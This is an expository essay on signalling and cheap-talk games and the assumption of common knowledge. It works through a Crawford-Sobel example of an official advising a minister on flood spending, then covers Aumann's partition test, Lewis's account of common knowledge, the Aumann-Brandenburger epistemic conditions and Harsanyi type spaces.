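# Common knowledge of the game in signalling and cheap-talk models, and why players act as if they had it

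## Sender-receiver games and what their players are assumed to know

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication between someone who knows a fact and someone who has to act on it. For example, an official who has studied the flood records of a river valley might advise a minister on how much to spend on defences there. The minister has no time to read the records and must rely on her report. But the official's department grows with its budget, so she always wants him to spend somewhat more than he would choose if he knew the same facts. Economists, game theorists and philosophers of language use these models to work out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has interests of her own.

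In nearly all of these models, the game itself is common knowledge, which means that each player knows what the other wants, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Real officials and ministers can hardly be sure of so much about each other. We need to understand the models before asking how far their conclusions depend on this assumption and why people so often behave as if it were true.

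### The game and its equilibria

Play begins when Nature, the theorists' name for chance, draws a state θ from a probability distribution called the prior. The state, here the severity of the flood risk, matters to both players, but only the sender observes it. The sender then sends a message, and the receiver sees it and chooses an action that affects them both. Whitmeyer (2019) uses this framework both for cheap talk, where messages are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs, and for costly signalling, where sending a message lowers the sender's payoff by an amount that depends on who the sender is.

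A sender's strategy assigns a message to every possible state, and a receiver's strategy assigns an action to every possible message, including messages the sender never uses. The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024) defines by three conditions in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. In every state, the sender's message must be best for her, given how the receiver responds to each message. After every message, the receiver's action must be best for him, given his beliefs about the state. Those beliefs must follow from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, wherever the rule applies.

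Bayes' rule does not apply to a message that the sender's strategy never produces, because the calculation would divide by zero. The receiver may then believe anything after seeing such a message. This freedom does little harm in cheap talk, because the receiver can treat an unexpected message as if it were one of the expected ones, and the sender then gains nothing by sending it. According to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, this approach fails when signals are costly. If employers treated applicants without a degree exactly like graduates, students would skip college and save the money.

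Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the official makes the same report whatever the records show and the minister ignores it. She has no reason to report anything else because he ignores her, and he has no reason to listen because her report never varies. This equilibrium exists even when the two want exactly the same thing, so the interesting question in any particular game is whether a better equilibrium also exists.

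### Three versions of the game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis studied players with no conflict of interest. His simplest game has two states, two signals and two acts, and in each state both players want the same act. Lewis illustrated it with the story of Paul Revere and the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston, who agreed on one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well. Lewis called an equilibrium a "signalling system" if each state has its own signal and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act. The lantern game has two signalling systems, as well as equilibria in which the sexton hangs the same number of lanterns whichever way the British come and Revere acts on his prior alone. With three or more states, there are also equilibria in which the signals distinguish some states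 but not others. Players with shared interests can therefore communicate fully, but they cannot work out from those interests alone which code is in use.

When the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, the receiver has reason to doubt what the sender says. If an employer asks applicants whether they are able, they will all say yes. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, proposed that education can credibly signal ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it costs able workers less than others. LSE's course notes on the paper, *Signaling and Screening* (2009), state the condition as a negative correlation between the cost of the signal and the worker's productivity.

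Suppose that an able worker is worth a wage of 2 and a less able one a wage of 1, and that a year of college costs the able worker 1/4 and the less able worker 1/2, in money and effort together. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain number of years of college and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage by 1. The less able worker will not meet it if it is two years or more, and the able worker will meet it if it is no more than four. Any requirement between two and four years therefore separates the workers perfectly, and employers' beliefs about everyone they hire turn out to be correct. There are infinitely many such requirements, and under all but the lowest, able workers spend more time in college than they need to. But an employer can draw the right inference from a degree only if he knows what college costs each kind of worker and the workers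 know what he will infer.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, removed the cost of the signal but kept the conflict of interest between sender and receiver. It was already fairly clear that players with identical interests can tell each other everything, and that cheap talk is worth no more than babbling when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Crawford and Sobel examined the intermediate case, in which the players agree on the direction in which the action should move with the state but disagree about its level. They proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true state. Under further assumptions, they also showed that the receiver does better as the players' preferences become more similar, provided the players settle on the equilibrium with the most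 intervals.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, but gave a correct proof of the same theorem. According to Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, the main lesson of the literature on one-off encounters is still that conflicting interests typically prevent full communication but allow some.

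### A worked example

The standard example can be solved by hand. The severity of the flood risk, θ, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The minister chooses a level of spending, a, on the same scale and wants it to equal θ. His payoff is −(a − θ)², so he loses the square of any error. The official's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so she wants spending of θ + b, where b is her bias. In this example, b is 1/20.

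Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here. If the minister took every report at face value, an official who saw a risk of 0.40 would report 0.45 and get the spending she wanted. If he learned to subtract 0.05 from her figures, she would learn to add 0.10. No fixed discount produces an equilibrium, because she can exaggerate further to offset whatever he subtracts.

Vague messages can solve this problem. Suppose the official says only "low", "middle" or "high", with one cutoff between low and middle and another between middle and high. The minister's best response to each word is the average of the states it covers, which is the midpoint of the interval because all states are equally likely. At a cutoff, the official must be indifferent between the words on either side. If she strictly preferred one, she would still prefer it slightly beyond the cutoff, so the cutoff would not be where the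 minister thinks it is. With squared losses, indifference means that her ideal spending at the cutoff is halfway between the minister's responses to the two words.

Write θₙ for the nth cutoff, with θ₀ = 0 at the bottom of the scale. The halfway condition is then

θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ],

which rearranges to

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2. The official's words become less precise as the risk she reports rises, which keeps her from exaggerating. When the risk is below a cutoff, using the word for the interval above it would raise spending too far above even her own ideal to be worthwhile.

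If there are N intervals and the lowest has length d, their lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 when N is 3 and 1.2 when N is 4, so the official can use at most three words with distinct meanings. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, the next about 0.333 and the highest about 0.533, so the cutoffs are at about 0.133 and 0.467.

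The halfway condition holds at the lower cutoff. An official who sees a risk of 0.133 wants spending of 0.183. Saying "low" would bring spending of 0.067 and saying "middle" would bring 0.300, each 0.117 away from what she wants.

There are two other equilibria, one with two intervals and the babbling equilibrium with one. The expected losses in the table follow from a formula in Wolitzky's lecture. The minister's loss is the variance of the state that remains after he hears the message, and the official's is that variance plus b².

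| Intervals | Cutoffs | Spending | Minister's expected loss | Official's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.500 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200, 0.700 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

Both players do best with three intervals. The official would do better still if she could commit to telling the whole truth, since her expected loss would fall to b², or 0.0025. She is vague because the minister would not believe anything more exact. Her vagueness gains her nothing on average, because he allows for it and spending still matches the average risk.

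Even a more patient or inventive pair could not manage a fourth word, because two equilibrium actions can never lie very close together. Between any two neighbouring actions there is a cutoff state at which the official is indifferent, and her ideal action in that state is midway between them. The lower action is the response to states below the cutoff, so it cannot be above the cutoff, while her ideal is above the cutoff by b. The lower action is therefore at least b below the midpoint, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of actions can therefore fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky gives the general version of this argument, which does not require quadratic preferences. In the quadratic example, a bias of 1/12 or more rules out three intervals, and a bias of 1/4 or more leaves only babbling.

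### What the official and the minister have to know

Every cutoff and every action in the table depends on b. The official needs to know how the minister will respond to each word to find her cutoffs, and the minister needs to know her cutoffs to find his responses. Each therefore has to solve the whole problem, starting from the same value of b. When a student in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture asks whether the receiver is aware of the sender's bias, the lecturer replies that the receiver knows it exactly. A model in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias would extend this one.

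Suppose the minister wrongly thinks that the official's bias is 1/10. At that value at most two intervals are possible, with a cutoff at 0.3, and he plans to spend 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". If she says "middle", he has no interpretation for it. Even if she uses only two words, she calculates the cutoff with b = 1/20 and gets 0.4. The right responses to her words would then be 0.20 and 0.70, so he spends too little whichever word she uses.

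The official and the minister can misunderstand each other even when both know her true bias. Suppose the bias is 1/20, but the official wrongly believes that the minister takes it to be 1/10 and is playing the two-word equilibrium for that value. She then expects him to spend 0.15 or 0.65. The midpoint is 0.40, so she is indifferent when the state is 0.35, and she moves her cutoff there. The minister, unaware of her mistake, still assumes that the cutoff is 0.4. He spends 0.20 or 0.70 when he should spend 0.175 or 0.675. A mistake one level further up, about what the official thinks the minister thinks she believes, could do similar damage. Modellers exclude all such mistakes by making the bias, b, common knowledge.

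In these examples, the equilibrium numbers are correct only for players whose beliefs about b agree at every level they reason about. The errors are small, however, so it would be premature to conclude that communication collapses without common knowledge.

Even when the players know the game, the payoffs do not determine which of the three equilibria in the table they will play. Wolitzky reports a condition, due to Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel (2008), that an official who sees the lowest possible risk should not wish she could prove it. The three-interval equilibrium meets this condition, since she wants spending of 0.05, gets 0.067, and would get 0 by proving the truth. With one or two intervals, she would prefer to prove it. The condition therefore selects the most informative equilibrium in this example, but it is an additional principle that does not follow from the payoffs.

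The game does not fix the meanings of the words either. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, shows that if the players swap the messages of a cheap-talk equilibrium, and the receiver adjusts his responses to match, they get another equilibrium with the same outcome. "Low" could mean high, as one lantern could have meant the sea. The official could therefore lie in every state to a minister who knew the code, although it is natural to read her three words as honest but incomplete statements, which Sobel notes is the standard interpretation. The minister knows the code, and which equilibrium they are in, because the definition of equilibrium requires each player to be right about the other's strategy. This is a separate assumption from common knowledge of the game.

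The bias is only one part of the game that modellers treat as shared. The full description has six parts, and a disagreement about any of them could change what a message conveys:

- The possible states. If the flood risk could take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, an official with a bias of 1/20 would have no reason to exaggerate. The truth would leave spending 0.05 below her ideal, and the smallest available overstatement would take it 0.20 above. On a continuous scale she can shade the figure slightly, and complete honesty breaks down.
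- The prior. Wolitzky takes the same four states with a bias of 3/16 and asks whether one message could cover the lower two and another the upper two. If all four are equally likely, the two actions are 1/8 and 5/8. An official who sees 1/4 wants 7/16, which is nearer to 5/8, so she claims that the risk is high and the arrangement fails. If 1/4 is much more likely than 0, and 3/4 much more likely than 1/2, the actions move close to 1/4 and 3/4. The lower one is now nearer to her ideal, and the arrangement holds.
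- The available messages. In cheap talk the official can say anything in any state. In models of verifiable information the facts limit what she can claim, and a minister who thought he was in that situation would put far too much trust in her.
- The available actions. The minister in the example can choose any level of spending. If he could only approve or reject a fixed scheme, and the official wanted approval whatever the risk, every equilibrium would be uninformative.
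- The payoffs. These include the bias and the squared losses and, in Spence's model, the cost of education to each kind of worker.
- The order of moves. The official speaks after she has seen the state, the minister acts after he has heard her, and neither can make a binding promise beforehand. If she could commit herself in advance to a rule for reporting, or he to a rule for responding, they could reach outcomes that cheap talk does not allow.

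## What common knowledge is, and which parts of the game it covers

Suppose the government fixes the budget of the official's department, so she no longer gains from higher spending and her bias falls to zero. She writes to tell the minister and encloses a copy of the order. He reads her letter and writes back, and she receives his reply. Both now know that her bias is zero, and each knows that the other knows it. But the minister cannot be sure that his reply arrived, so the zero bias is not common knowledge.

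### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Theorists make this precise with a list of possible states of the world. Each is a complete account of how things might be, including the official's bias and which letters arrived, so it covers much more than the state θ, which is only the flood risk. A player usually cannot tell all of these states apart. She knows a fact if it is true in every state that she cannot distinguish from the actual one. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied this definition to networks of computers and built up the knowledge of a group from it:

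- Kᵢφ means that player i knows the fact φ.
- Eφ, or mutual knowledge, means that everyone knows φ.
- Eᵏφ repeats "everyone knows that" k times, so E²φ is E(Eφ) and Eᵏ⁺¹φ is E(Eᵏφ).
- Cφ, or common knowledge, means that Eᵏφ holds for every k, however large.

Players who fit this definition reason better than real people. They know every logical consequence of what they know, and they always know whether they know something. So when common knowledge fails in these models, the cause is what the players have observed, not a mistake in their reasoning.

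One extra level can change what people can work out. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already knew what he announced, but Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement, she knows that he knows. When Bob cannot answer the first question, she realises that he must have seen mud on her, so she answers yes to the second, as does Bob by the same reasoning. With k muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹ holds before the announcement, and the children need Eᵏ to solve the puzzle. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

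### A zero bias that is not common knowledge

Four states of the world are enough to describe the official's letters.

| State | Bias | What happens to the letters | Official cannot rule out | Minister cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zero | her letter and his reply both arrive | only 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | zero | her letter arrives, his reply goes astray | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | zero | her letter goes astray | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
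| 4 | positive | there is no order, so she does not write | only 4 | 3 and 4 |

The official always knows her own bias, but if she has written and hears nothing back, she cannot tell whether her letter or his reply was lost. If the minister receives no letter, he cannot tell whether she sent one, and if he receives one, he cannot tell whether his reply arrived. A player's partition groups the states that the player cannot tell apart. The official's is {1}, {2,3}, {4} and the minister's is {1,2}, {3,4}.

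Let φ be the fact that the bias is zero, which is true in states 1, 2 and 3. The official knows φ in all three states, but the minister knows it only in states 1 and 2, so Eφ holds in those two. E²φ requires both players to know that the true state is 1 or 2. The minister knows this in both states, but the official knows it only in state 1, when she has received his reply, so E²φ holds only in state 1. E³φ requires both to know that the true state is 1, which the minister never knows. E³φ therefore holds in no state, and neither does any higher level.

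In state 1, then, the minister does not know that the official knows that he knows that her bias is zero. Even this gap could affect their behaviour. An official who gets no reply may suspect that the minister is still marking her figures down. She may then raise them to compensate, even though she now wants exactly the spending he wants. The minister cannot rule out that she got no reply, so he has some reason to mark her figures down after all.

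The official could acknowledge his reply, but she would not know whether her acknowledgement had arrived. Halpern and Moses proved that no number of such messages can create common knowledge when any of them may be lost.

### A test by partitions

In a larger model, checking the levels one at a time could take very long. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, replaced the series with one test, which uses a list of states. We start the list with the true state and add every state that at least one player cannot distinguish from it. We then add every state that at least one player cannot distinguish from a state already on the list, and repeat this until no more can be added. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every state on the list.

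The test works because each round of additions corresponds to one more "everyone knows that". Eᵏφ holds exactly when φ is true in every state included after k rounds. In the example, the minister cannot rule out state 2 in state 1, the official cannot rule out state 3 in state 2, and the minister cannot rule out state 4 in state 3. The bias is positive in state 4, so it is not common knowledge in any of the four states that the bias is zero. Aumann stated the test in terms of the "meet" of the two partitions, the finest partition that never separates states that either player cannot tell apart. Here the meet has only one cell, {1,2,3,4}, so the players have common knowledge only of what is true in all four states.

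Now suppose the government prints every such order in a gazette, which the minister always reads. He can then tell state 3 from state 4, and his partition becomes {1,2}, {3}, {4}. Starting from state 1, the test adds state 2 and then state 3, and stops there, so the zero bias is now common knowledge in all three states. Letters go astray as often as before, and in state 2 the official still doesn't know what happened to hers, but no chain of doubts leads to a state in which she is biased.

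The gazette makes this difference only because the official knows that the minister reads it. Aumann pointed out that his model implicitly treats the partitions as common knowledge. He argued that this does not make the model less general, because a full description of a state includes who learns what in it. If the official doubted that the minister read the gazette, the modeller would have to add states in which the minister does not read it. The assumption is harmless only if the list of states covers every such doubt, including doubts about doubts.

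Aumann used the test to prove that two people with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event. If the first person's probability is q₁ throughout the cell of the meet that contains the true state, then the event's probability given that cell is also q₁. By the same argument, it equals the second person's probability, q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

Mutual knowledge is not enough for this result. His counterexample has four equally likely states, w, x, y and z, and an event that happens in w and z. One person can tell only whether the state is in {w,x} or {y,z}, and the other can tell only whether it is z. In state w, the first assigns the event a probability of 1/2 and the second assigns it 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, but the probabilities still differ. They are not common knowledge, because the second person thinks the state might be y,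 in which case the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

### Can a finite mind have common knowledge?

Common knowledge, as defined above, is an infinite list of conditions. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses a common objection, made by the psychologist Herbert Clark among others, that nobody's mind is large enough to hold infinitely many beliefs about other people's beliefs.

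One reply is that common knowledge also has a finite definition:

C(φ) = E(φ and C(φ)).

A fact φ is common knowledge if everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. Because this definition refers to itself, it can be treated as an equation whose unknown is a set of states, X. X must contain exactly the states in which everyone knows both φ and that the true state is in X. The equation may have several solutions, and common knowledge is the largest, called the greatest fixed point. In the original example, the only solution is the empty set, so the zero bias is not common knowledge in any state. With the gazette, the largest solution is {1,2,3}.

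If everyone knows that φ is common knowledge, then everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and repeating this step gives each higher level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces this approach to the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Jon Barwise, and explains it with a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. The waiter and guest are then in a situation in which both have heard him say it and both know that they are in that situation, which is all they have to grasp. Barwise thought his definition was more general than the infinite list of levels, but under the usual assumptions about knowledge the two are equivalent, and the partition test identifies the same facts as common knowledge.

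A fact is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it is true. Such a fact can be used to prove common knowledge. By the induction rule in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), if everyone also knows φ whenever the self-evident fact is true, then φ is common knowledge whenever that fact is true. This rule and the fixed-point principle together characterise common knowledge completely. In a model with finitely many states, the later conditions in the infinite list add nothing new. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) cites a proof by Fischer and Immerman that in such systems common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵐ for some finite m. In the example of the letters, m is 3.

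Lederman adds that having infinitely many beliefs is not unusual. For example, he believes, for every positive number n, that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times. He did not have to form these beliefs one at a time.

These replies address the worry about storage, but nested beliefs are also hard to follow. Lederman cites experiments in which people did little better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. A guest who loses track after the third level can still be in the waiter's situation. Whether she knows the sixth level, or would know it only if she could think it through, depends on how strictly one defines knowledge.

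Perhaps, then, people need only a few levels. Lederman considers a professor who will pay her students $10 each if they all write down the same American state, other than the one they are in. The students have an obvious answer if she tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, but not if she whispers it to each of them and adds that she is telling nobody else, even though they all know it. She could create any finite number of levels with more elaborate whispers, apparently without making the fact public, and many philosophers have concluded that no finite number is enough. But students might fail to follow the longer whispers, or doubt that their classmates had. Four levels, say, might be enough for people who really had them, and Lederman finds this reply appealing.

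### Lewis's reasons to believe

When Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in *Convention*, he did not define it by an infinite list, and he did not require knowledge. He began with some public state of affairs, A. For example, a clerk might read out the order fixing the department's budget at a meeting that the official and the minister both attend. According to Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, Lewis counted a fact φ as common knowledge if A meets three conditions:

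1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to everyone that φ.

A "indicates" B to a person if a reason to believe A would thereby give that person a reason to believe B. Lewis also assumed that people have reason to believe they share background information and standards of inference.

The minister was at the meeting, so he has reason to believe that the clerk read the order and hence that the official's bias is zero. He also has reason to believe that the official heard it and draws the same conclusions from it as he does, so he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe that her bias is zero. She can reason about him in the same way, and he has reason to believe that too, which takes him to the third level. The argument can continue indefinitely without new evidence.

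Nobody has to reason through the whole chain. Lewis called it "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning", and he expected people to form actual beliefs only at the first few levels. Vromen found a gap in the argument, where Lewis assumed without proof that a person can infer what A indicates to others from what it indicates to him. In Vromen's repaired version, the reason at each level combines reasons from the levels below, so the reasons become more and more complicated. This might explain why people stop after the first few levels.

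Lewis later regretted the name, since what people have reason to believe may not be true. *What Is Common Knowledge?* argues that theorists should bring the modern concept closer to his formulation. The two can give different answers about the same situation. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, show this with a game show in which two contestants look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Both can see that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and each can see the other looking. But each judges heights with a margin of error of 10 cm, and this is public too. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one contestant, then for all he knows it looks 290 cm tall to the other, who would then have to allow that it might look 280 cm tall to him. The chain reaches 100 cm after twenty steps, so in the iterated sense they do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than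 100 cm.

Bozdag and Roy argue that the contestants can still have common knowledge in Lewis's sense, because a person can have good reason to believe something without ruling out every alternative. They assume that the shared scene gives the contestants the reasons Lewis's conditions require, so their argument shows only that the two verdicts are consistent.

The official's bias is also a matter of degree. Suppose it is 0.05 and the minister can estimate it only to within 0.01, and both know this. The official must allow that his estimate may be 0.06. If it were, he would have to allow that her bias might be 0.07, and so on. After twenty steps the chain reaches 0.25, where only babbling is possible. So however small the margin of error, it is not common knowledge in the iterated sense that she can tell him anything at all, though it may well be common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

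### Payoffs, rationality, strategies and words

When modellers say that the game is common knowledge, they mean that its formal description, including the payoffs, is common knowledge. The assumption does not cover the players' rationality, the strategies they are using or the meanings of their words.

A player is rational if they do what is best given their beliefs. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, call common knowledge of rationality a fundamental assumption of standard game theory, though most applications leave it unstated. Common knowledge of rationality can fail even when the payoffs are common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that the bias is 1/20, but the official thinks that the minister copies her figure into the budget without considering it. She will then report the true risk plus 0.05. If he does consider the figure, and does not realise what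 she thinks of him, he is likely to misinterpret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Lewis, in which two people coordinate because each believes that the other acts mindlessly. Lewis refused to call this a convention, because it depends on both of them being wrong about each other.

Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality does not determine the players' strategies. The sexton and Paul Revere could have common knowledge that they wanted the same thing and that both were rational, and still attach different meanings to one lantern. Similarly, the official could be using three words while the minister thought she was using two.

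The meaning of a word is also different from a player's strategy for using it. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the example of Ann, who asks Bob what he thought of "the movie" after they have seen *Monkey Business* together. For Bob to answer properly, they need common knowledge of which film she means, whatever their preferences. The lanterns had no meaning apart from the code, and Lewis treated the conventions of language as equilibria of the same kind. But once interests conflict, a speaker can depart from a word's ordinary meaning. The minister may know what "middle" means in English without knowing which risks the official uses it for.

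### What two players need to know for equilibrium

Players who know each other's strategies need to know very little else to be in a Nash equilibrium. If each is rational, knows his or her own payoffs and knows what the other will do, then each chooses a best response to the other, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. For example, a minister who has learned from long experience which risks an official calls "low", "middle" and "high" can choose the right level of spending without knowing the official's bias. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* with this observation, then ask what players need if they are unsure of each other's strategies.

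A player's conjecture assigns a probability to each strategy the other player might be using. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that in a two-player game, mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of rationality and of the conjectures is enough for the conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. "Knowing" something here means assigning it a probability of 1.

The minister knows that the official is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him. Any strategy that he thinks she might be using must therefore be a best response to that conjecture. The same argument applies to any strategy that she thinks he might be using. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, so the two form an equilibrium.

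The proof uses only one level of knowledge about each of these things. One of the two had written in 1987 that a game-theoretic model must be common knowledge or the analysis is incoherent, but they withdrew the claim in this paper. With three or more players, their theorem needs a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. In their three-player example, even mutual knowledge of the conjectures to a very high level is not enough.

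Because the official and the minister are the only two players, they do not need the endless series of beliefs about b. It is enough that each knows the payoffs, which here include the bias and the prior, knows that both players are rational, and knows the other's conjecture. The theorem is for games with finitely many choices, so the flood risk and the spending would have to be in, say, whole percentage points. These conditions do not select an equilibrium, since players could meet them in any equilibrium of the flood game, including babbling. They also guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than a perfect Bayesian one. In Spence's model, a Nash equilibrium does not require employers to respond sensibly to a level of education that nobody chooses.

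Knowing the other player's conjecture is the most demanding condition. It failed in the earlier example, where the official was wrong about what the minister believed her bias to be. Both players were rational and knew the payoffs, but neither knew the other's conjecture, and they did not play an equilibrium. Her mistaken higher-order belief led to this outcome by making her wrong about what he expected.

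Aumann and Brandenburger concede that it is not obvious how anyone could know what another player thinks. Their example is a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her, but they do not put much weight on this example. An official and a minister who have worked together for years might similarly know each other's expectations from past reports and budgets. Two strangers who had to work out each other's expectations from the payoffs alone would each have to ask what the other believes about b, and what the other thinks they believe. They would then need the higher levels of belief that the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

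## Why beliefs about the game form an infinite tree

Suppose the official and the minister are strangers of this kind. The minister has heard a rumour that the government has fixed the budget of the official's department. Her bias is 0 if the rumour is true and 1/20 if it is false. She knows whether it is true, but he does not. He has to decide how likely each bias is before he can interpret her report, and she has to guess what he has decided before she can write it. His reading of the report then depends on what he thinks she guessed, and so on without end.

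### Building the tree

The tree starts with a fork between the two biases. The minister assigns a probability to her being biased, say 1/4 if he trusts the source of the rumour and 3/4 if he does not. He knows this probability but she does not, which makes a second fork. She assigns a probability to his being wary, and he does not know what it is. If that probability can also take two values, there is a third fork, and her uncertainty about his view of it makes a fourth.

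The answer at one fork does not determine the answer at the next. If a minister thinks she is probably biased, he may be sure that she thinks he trusts her, or sure that she thinks he doesn't. With two possible answers at each fork, the tree has two branches at the first level, four at the second and 2ᵏ at level k, which is about a thousand at the tenth level and a million at the twentieth.

The players also need probabilities for combinations of answers. An unbiased official has seen the order that fixed her budget and may expect him to have heard about it, so she is more likely than a biased official to think that he trusts her. He would miss this connection if he considered her bias separately from whether she thinks he trusts her.

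### How a doubt at each level changes behaviour

Suppose the official reports on a form with only two boxes, "low" and "high". If it were common knowledge that her bias was 0, she would tick "high" for any risk above 0.50, and the minister would spend 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". If it were common knowledge that her bias was 1/20, the cutoff would be 0.40, and he would spend 0.20 after "low" and 0.70 after "high".

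In the table, her actual bias is 0. The minister at level 1 is certain that she is biased and thinks this is common knowledge. At each later level, one player knows that the bias is 0 but is certain that the other player is the mistaken one from the previous level.

| Level | Mistaken belief | Best choice given that belief | Choice without the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He thinks she is biased | Spend 0.20 or 0.70 | Spend 0.25 or 0.75 |
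| 2 | She thinks he thinks she is biased | Tick "high" above 0.45 | Tick "high" above 0.50 |
| 3 | He thinks she thinks he thinks she is biased | Spend 0.225 or 0.725 | Spend 0.25 or 0.75 |
| 4 | She thinks he thinks she thinks he thinks she is biased | Tick "high" above 0.475 | Tick "high" above 0.50 |

At level 2 the official expects spending of 0.20 or 0.70. She wants spending to equal the risk, so she ticks "low" below the midpoint, 0.45, and "high" above it. The minister at level 3 expects that cutoff and spends the average risk on the side she reports. An unbiased official who sees a risk of 0.48 will tick "low" if she has no doubts about the minister, but "high" if she has the mistaken belief at level 2 or level 4.

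Here the effect of a doubt halves with every two levels, so distant branches hardly matter. In some other games the effect does not shrink in this way, and a doubt at a very high level can change the equilibrium completely.

In an experiment, Thaler (2023), *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, found people responding to second-level beliefs. Senders learned the answer to a political question and sent another participant either the true answer or a false one. Some senders earned more if the receiver rated the message as likely to be true. These senders were 7.1 percentage points more likely to send the false answer when it suited the receiver's party than when the true answer did, even among receivers with the same prior belief. They expected receivers to trust welcome news too readily. Receivers did not allow for this, and rated senders with and without the incentive about equally truthful.

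### How common knowledge removes the tree

If it is common knowledge that the bias is 0, only one branch at each fork has positive probability. One player is certain that the bias is 0, the other is certain that the first is certain, and so on at every level. The modeller can therefore write b = 0 and ignore the rest of the tree.

This works even if the minister doesn't know the bias. Suppose it is common knowledge that he thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 1/20. The tree still has its first fork, because he is unsure of the bias, but there are no later forks at which anyone is unsure of another's beliefs. In the equilibrium of the two-box game, an unbiased official ticks "high" when the true value is above about 0.475, and a biased one when it is above about 0.425. The minister spends about 0.724 if "high" is ticked and about 0.226 otherwise.

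Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, compares situations of this kind to poker, where the players do not know each other's cards but have common knowledge of the deck and the rules. Theorists call this imperfect information, and use the term incomplete information when the structure of the game itself is not common knowledge. Morris suggests that almost every economic situation of interest involves incomplete information.

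Even when the payoffs are common knowledge, a similar regress arises about what the players will do. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Thomas Schelling, Liz and Robert have lost each other in a department store with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. Whether she goes there depends on how confident she is that he will, and so on. Theorists can treat this regress like the one about payoffs, by adding the players' choices to the things the players are unsure about.

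### Harsanyi's types

In three papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to represent an infinite tree by a short list of types. A type covers everything a player knows privately, including his or her payoffs and beliefs. Each type has one probability distribution over the unknown payoffs and the other player's types. The minister's doubts about the official could be part of a type space with four types:

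| Type | Beliefs about the other player |
|---|---|
| Unbiased official (b = 0) | Trusting with probability 3/4, wary with probability 1/4 |
| Biased official (b = 1/20) | Trusting with probability 1/4, wary with probability 3/4 |
| Trusting minister | Unbiased with probability 3/4, biased with probability 1/4 |
| Wary minister | Unbiased with probability 1/4, biased with probability 3/4 |

These four rows determine every level of the tree. The trusting minister thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the official is biased. Since a biased official gives a probability of 3/4 to his being wary and an unbiased one gives it 1/4, he thinks there is a 1/4 chance that her probability is 3/4 and a 3/4 chance that it is 1/4. To find what he thinks she thinks he believes about her, we look up the ministers' rows again, and we can repeat this for as many levels as we like.

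An equilibrium now needs only a strategy for each type that is a best response to the others' strategies, so the players do not have to work through the levels. In the two-box game, the unbiased official ticks "high" for values above about 0.479, and the biased official does so for values above about 0.422. The trusting minister spends about 0.233 after "low" and 0.732 after "high", and the wary minister spends about 0.219 and 0.717.

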